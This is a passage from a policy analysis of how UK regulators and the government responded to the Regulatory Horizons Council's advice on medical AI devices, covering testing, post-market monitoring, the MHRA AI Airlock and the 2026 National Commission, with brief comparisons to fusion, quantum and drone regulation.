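Approval does not show that the tool will work with a particular hospital's cameras and patients, so the Council's seventh recommendation suggested testing it there on old images or running a silent trial. In a silent trial, the tool analyses new patients' photographs, but staff make their decisions without seeing its answers and compare the two afterwards. This should expose a serious problem with the cameras. It would reveal much less about the smaller group, because one hospital may see only a few cases from that group in a year.

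The government accepted local testing in principle and planned to cover it in guidance on good practice. This leaves hospitals free to skip it.

### After the tool goes into use

The Council found that reporting of faults in medical devices depended on individuals spotting a problem and taking the trouble to report it, and it repeated a complaint that the system was little more than a "voluntary complaints service". A decline in an AI tool's performance could therefore go unnoticed. A missed case of eye disease, for example, may not come to light for years, so few people would report one.

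The Council wanted devices to be monitored continuously after they go on sale (post-market surveillance), and wanted hospitals to use AIaMD only where this was in place. Staff from the hospital and the manufacturer would examine errors together in a secure NHS data system, where they could analyse patient records without taking copies away. It also wanted approved bodies to pass all their safety and performance data to the MHRA. This matters most for the smaller group, because pooling results from many hospitals is the surest way to gather enough of its cases.

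The government accepted the recommendation and promised stronger duties on manufacturers. These duties took effect in June 2025, according to the MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). The Council deserves little credit for them, because the MHRA had started consulting on new device rules in 2021. The government did not mention the central pool of data in its reply.

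If monitoring finds a problem, the firm may want to retrain the model. A predetermined change control plan would let it do so without a new review each time. Gilbert explains that such a plan lists the permitted changes and sets out how the manufacturer will make them. Suppose the firm has raised the tool's detection rate in the smaller group to 92% and the minimum safe rate is 85%. The plan might require retraining on recent photographs if the rate fell below 89%, which leaves a margin above the safe minimum. It would not let the firm use the tool to look for a different disease.

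Merron confirmed that the MHRA already intended to introduce these plans. She accepted the rest of the ninth recommendation only in principle. The Council had wanted manufacturers to be able to retrain their models inside secure NHS data systems, but she replied that much of this lay outside the MHRA's remit.

The government gave a similar answer to the tenth recommendation, which was that every hospital and manufacturer should agree before use what they would do if a device's performance fell, including a "plan B" in case they had to withdraw it. For retinal screening, plan B probably means keeping staff who can read the photographs, since a hospital without them would have to stop screening if it withdrew the device. The government agreed with the idea but said that it belonged in the rules for buying equipment, not in the medical device regulations. The distinction is reasonable, but the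 reply came from the health department, which is responsible for more than the MHRA, and it did not commit anyone to changing the buying rules.

### What the public can find out

The Council called for work to start urgently on a searchable public register of AIaMD. The register would list each product's risk class, the manufacturer's statement of intended use and a plain-English summary. The Council also wanted a public database of errors and harms.

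The government answered that the MHRA's public database of registered devices already shows each device's risk class and legal manufacturer. It encourages manufacturers to publish the intended use as well, but had no plans to require it. The intended use is the most useful part, because a device only has to be safe for the people within that use. Without it, a patient who looks up the retinal tool may not be able to tell whether the manufacturer meant it for someone like them.

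The government accepted the Council's other proposals on openness, which were less demanding. It cited a joint advice service, run by the MHRA, NICE and two other bodies, that helps firms understand the rules. It also promised guidance that would encourage manufacturers to involve patients.

### Foreign approvals

If the retinal tool already had approval abroad, the Council did not want UK bodies to repeat all the same checks. It recommended that the UK soon start recognising approvals from places with suitable standards, such as the US and the EU, and later negotiate agreements for them to recognise UK approvals too. This would bring products to patients sooner and save the time of scarce regulatory staff.

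By recognising foreign approvals, the UK risks repeating another regulator's mistakes. The Council would recognise only systems at least as robust as the UK's, including on bias. Some of the people it consulted thought it unsafe to rely on foreign approvals granted to AI devices for being "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. Even a rigorous foreign review may provide little evidence of how a tool performs on British patients, so local testing would still matter.

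The government accepted this recommendation in full and was already working on a scheme. The draft 2026 Regulations include a route for devices approved in Australia, Canada or the US. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*, they are expected to be adopted in late 2026. The UK government's *Implementation of the future regulations* announced a consultation on accepting the EU's CE safety mark indefinitely in Great Britain.

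## What followed from the advice

The MHRA was already looking for ways to improve the rules on medical AI before the government's reply of March 2025. In spring 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it works with developers to find out how the existing rules apply to new AI devices. A larger inquiry, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, followed in 2025. Both took up problems that the Regulatory Horizons Council had raised in 2022, but the MHRA had been working on many of them before the Council reported.

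### The AI Airlock

The Airlock began with the £1 million that the NHS AI Lab provided in October 2023. The MHRA ran the pilot with the NHS and Team AB, the association of UK approved bodies. The pilot covered four products and ended in spring 2025. In October 2025 the MHRA published four reports on the pilot and announced seven tools for a second phase, according to Digital Health's *Seven AI tools selected for second phase of MHRA AI Airlock* (2025).

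The second phase attracted 51 applications, about three-quarters of them from micro and small firms. Most of the products were still prototypes or had not reached clinical testing. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes three problems that the agency studied with the seven developers:

- **When software becomes a medical device.** One product, TORTUS, listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The MHRA wanted to know at what point such a tool stops merely recording and starts to influence the doctor's decisions, for example by suggesting diagnostic codes.
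- **How to monitor and update a device.** NHS England brought a tool that summarises a patient's hospital stay at discharge. The question was whether an existing NHS data platform could help to monitor the tool and support a predetermined change control plan.
- **How to measure the performance of AI in laboratory tests.** Traditional measures assume that a test detects a physical substance in a sample, which some AI tests do not do.

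Much of the work took place in workshops, where developers, regulators, clinicians and other experts discussed how the rules would apply to a particular product.

The findings support the Council's view that checking a product before sale is not enough. The MHRA concluded that controlled tests do not reproduce real conditions closely enough, so manufacturers should plan their monitoring from the start. It also found that products based on large language models may go beyond their intended purpose without active safeguards. For instance, a note-taking tool might start to offer diagnoses even though its manufacturer never decided to add that function.

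The report was more cautious about human oversight than the Council had been. People tend to check a tool less carefully once they get used to it being right. A doctor who has approved 500 correct summaries may barely read the next one, so requiring a human to approve every output could offer less protection over time. The MHRA therefore wants manufacturers to monitor whether oversight still works.

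The report also warns that a statistically significant change in performance may not matter to patients. A manufacturer that pools a million results could detect a fall in accuracy of a tenth of a percentage point, which would often make little difference to patients' care. The report recommends choosing thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds, and monitoring subgroups separately where their results matter clinically.

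The government told the Regulatory Horizons Council in its reply that it had no plans to make manufacturers publish a device's intended use. That seemed to settle the question, but fifteen months later the Airlock report recommended that the MHRA consider publishing statements of intended use alongside device registrations.

The MHRA hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the second phase. Participants were very satisfied with the programme and valued the chance to speak openly with the regulator, though some found the workshops too theoretical or thought that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Their most consistent concern was that the discussions had not yet led to clear guidance or changes in policy. The evaluation drew mainly on participants' experiences, so it provides little evidence of whether the Airlock has made any device safer.

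The shortage of guidance is a problem for the Council's "legislatively light" approach. The government had promised guidance on bias and interpretability in March 2025, but in June 2026 the Airlock report still recommended that the MHRA publish broad guidance on how the rules apply to AI devices. The Airlock's reports can't substitute for this guidance because, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, they are not formal guidance. The programme report also recommended that predetermined change control plans have a basis in law.

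The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, and applications opened that October. This is closer to the long-term funding the Council wanted, but it pays for one programme, not the MHRA's work on devices as a whole. The new phase will focus on monitoring devices in use.

### The missing review of generative AI

The health minister Baroness Merron wrote in March 2025 that she had asked her officials to talk to the Council "with a view to formally commissioning a review" of generative AI in healthcare.

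There is no clear evidence that this review took place. The Council does not appear to have published one, and its published minutes stop in September 2024, so they cannot show whether the talks had any result. The National Commission may have taken the review's place, since the MHRA set it up six months after the minister's letter, under the person who had led the Council's work on medical AI, and it also considered generative AI. But this is an inference from the timing and the subject, and the government may instead have dropped the idea.

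### The National Commission

The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025 to advise it on a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare. Alastair Denniston chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* page lists ten other members, including doctors, researchers, a leading writer on AI and the legal profession, and the head of a US coalition on health AI.

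The Commission's remit was wider than that of the Council's 2022 report, covering professional practice, accountability and how hospitals manage AI as well as medical devices. Like the Council, it could only advise. It recommended more powers for the MHRA, which had provided its secretariat.

The national commission into AI regulation had much more evidence than the Council, which had relied mainly on 25 interviewees and an industry workshop. The commission's call for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026 drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The respondents were not a representative sample, but their view seems at odds with the government's position a year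 earlier, when it told the Council that existing device rules covered the main risks of medical AI appropriately.

The Commission also used representative polling and workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. They also thought that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. This resembles the Council's idea of "safe for all", but it compares care using AI with the care people would otherwise receive. A tool could be less accurate for one group than for another and still improve on the care that the first group had before.

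The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A hospital would first use a new model under close supervision and within tight limits. The manufacturer would gather evidence from this use, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation if the model proved safe and effective.

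Many of the main recommendations have a counterpart in the Council's report:

| Subject | Council, 2022 | Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Earlier use of some devices, including through provisional registration | Staged authorisation under close supervision |
| Monitoring | Active monitoring as a condition of use | Continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life |
| Updates | Model updates inside secure NHS data systems | A way to authorise planned changes in advance |
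| Contracts | Agreement before use on faults and withdrawal | Contracts that set out each side's risk controls and commitments |
| Public information | A register of devices and a database of errors and harms | Searchable safety information, including adverse incidents |
| Fairness | Evidence on bias, with separate results for different groups | Health equity as a critical part of safety and performance |

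The Commission developed some of these ideas further. Its staged route would use healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, and would add controls while the evidence comes in. This would reduce the risk that came with provisional registration, though it would still be hard to gather enough evidence about small groups if only a few hospitals took part.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes other proposals that were not among the Council's 15 recommendations, including fines for manufacturers that break the law and work on redress for patients who receive poor care. The Commission also wanted patients to know when AI plays a part in their treatment. It proposed duties for healthcare providers and professionals as well as manufacturers, so that frontline staff would not bear all the responsibility once a device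 was in use.

The Commission also recommended changing the definition of a medical device and the system of risk classes. Many manufacturers place their own AI software in Class I, the lowest class, and the Commission thought some of these products might need more oversight. The Council had not recommended this, but the MHRA had already identified the problem in its 2022 reform plan.

The Commission seems more willing than the Council to change the law, since new fines and a new legal definition would probably need legislation. The two approaches can still work together, with the law setting the duties and guidance explaining how to meet them.

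The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Denniston said he was "delighted", according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). But for several recommendations, acceptance only starts a longer process. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the government will "explore" staged authorisation, and the MHRA will begin consulting in 2027 on how AI devices are defined and classified. A timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

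The MHRA also promised draft guidance by December 2026, four years after the Council's report, on how to manage changes to AI devices. No change to the MHRA's rules could ensure that the NHS has the capacity and skills to use and monitor AI safely, which Jennifer Dixon, a member of the Commission who runs the Health Foundation, said would be the real test.

### How much credit the Council can take

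The Council endorsed much of the reform of medical AI but started little of it. The MHRA's reform programme was already under way, and the government had described its wider plans for device law in June 2022, five months before the Council reported. That earlier work included stronger monitoring and predetermined change control plans. When Merron replied in 2025, she described the reforms as "aligned with" most of the Council's recommendations, which does not imply that the recommendations led to them.

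The Council's influence on the Airlock is less clear. The NHS AI Lab funded it 11 months after the Council's report and 17 months before the full reply, so the report could have influenced that decision. But the report's 15 recommendations did not include setting up a sandbox, and the reply did not credit the Council with the idea. Sandboxes were already common among UK regulators, and Sir Patrick Vallance had proposed one for AI in early 2023. The Council may have strengthened the case for the Airlock, but the MHRA had many other reasons to try it.

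The strongest link between the Council's report and the Commission is Denniston, who led both pieces of work. The two have much in common, but this is weak evidence that the MHRA was following the Council, because he might have brought the same ideas to the Commission if the Council had never existed. However, the Council gave him the time, staff and contacts to work them out in 2022, and his report may have helped make him a natural choice as chair.

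The most obvious result of the Council's report was a proposal to review generative AI, but that review seems not to have happened in the form the minister suggested.

The government's position seems to have moved furthest on openness. In 2025 it accepted the Council's proposal for a public register only in principle, but in 2026 it fully accepted the Commission's recommendation that people should be able to search for safety information about particular devices. The proposals differ but have the same purpose. The Council made the argument first, but the government moved only after the Commission made it with evidence from more than 12,000 people.

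### Fusion, quantum technologies, drones and neurotechnology

The Council has a better claim to have influenced the law on fusion energy. Fusion joins atoms, whereas conventional nuclear power stations split them. It cannot cause a runaway chain reaction, although a fusion plant would still contain radioactive material. In 2021 the Council advised the government to leave fusion with the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, which already oversaw the UK's fusion experiments, and not to require fusion plants to have the nuclear site licence that conventional nuclear power stations need.

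The government proposed the same approach in October 2021 and confirmed it in 2022 after a consultation. The Energy Act 2023 then made clear that a fusion plant does not need a nuclear site licence. The Council was supporting an arrangement that already existed, and ministers who wanted to build a prototype plant had good reason to like its advice. But the advice came before the government's formal proposal, dealt with a specific legal question, and matched the eventual law.

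The Council made 14 recommendations on quantum technologies in 2024. It thought it was too early to regulate the whole field and preferred to look at particular uses, with standards and early discussion between regulators and industry. The Regulatory Innovation Office credits the Council's report with leading to the creation of the Quantum Regulators' Forum. The office now houses the Council, so it has an interest in showing that the advice worked, but its claim is at least specific. Setting up a forum is much easier than changing the law, and the forum will matter only if the regulators do something useful with it.

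The Council's influence on drone regulation is harder to separate from work already under way. Its 2021 report favoured rules that would let firms move from trials to wider commercial use. In April 2025 the Civil Aviation Authority introduced a new method for assessing the risks of more complex drone flights. The method should help firms, but the authority adapted it from an international one and had been working on drones before the Council chose the subject.

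The Council's 2022 report on neurotechnology looked at how to deal with gaps in regulation. For example, some headsets that stimulate the brain are sold to improve concentration or wellbeing, so they may fall outside the rules for medical devices even if they carry similar risks. The report does not seem to have led to as clear a change as the Council's fusion report did, perhaps because no part of government was clearly responsible for neurotechnology.

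Fusion and quantum technologies shared some advantages. The government already wanted both industries to grow, and the Council gave its advice before the rules were settled. The government could also take a definite step in each case, by exempting fusion plants from a licence and by bringing regulators together on quantum technologies. Medical AI had strong political support too, but the Council asked for changes from the MHRA, approved bodies, manufacturers and individual hospitals, and many of those changes needed money or staff that the Council could not provide.
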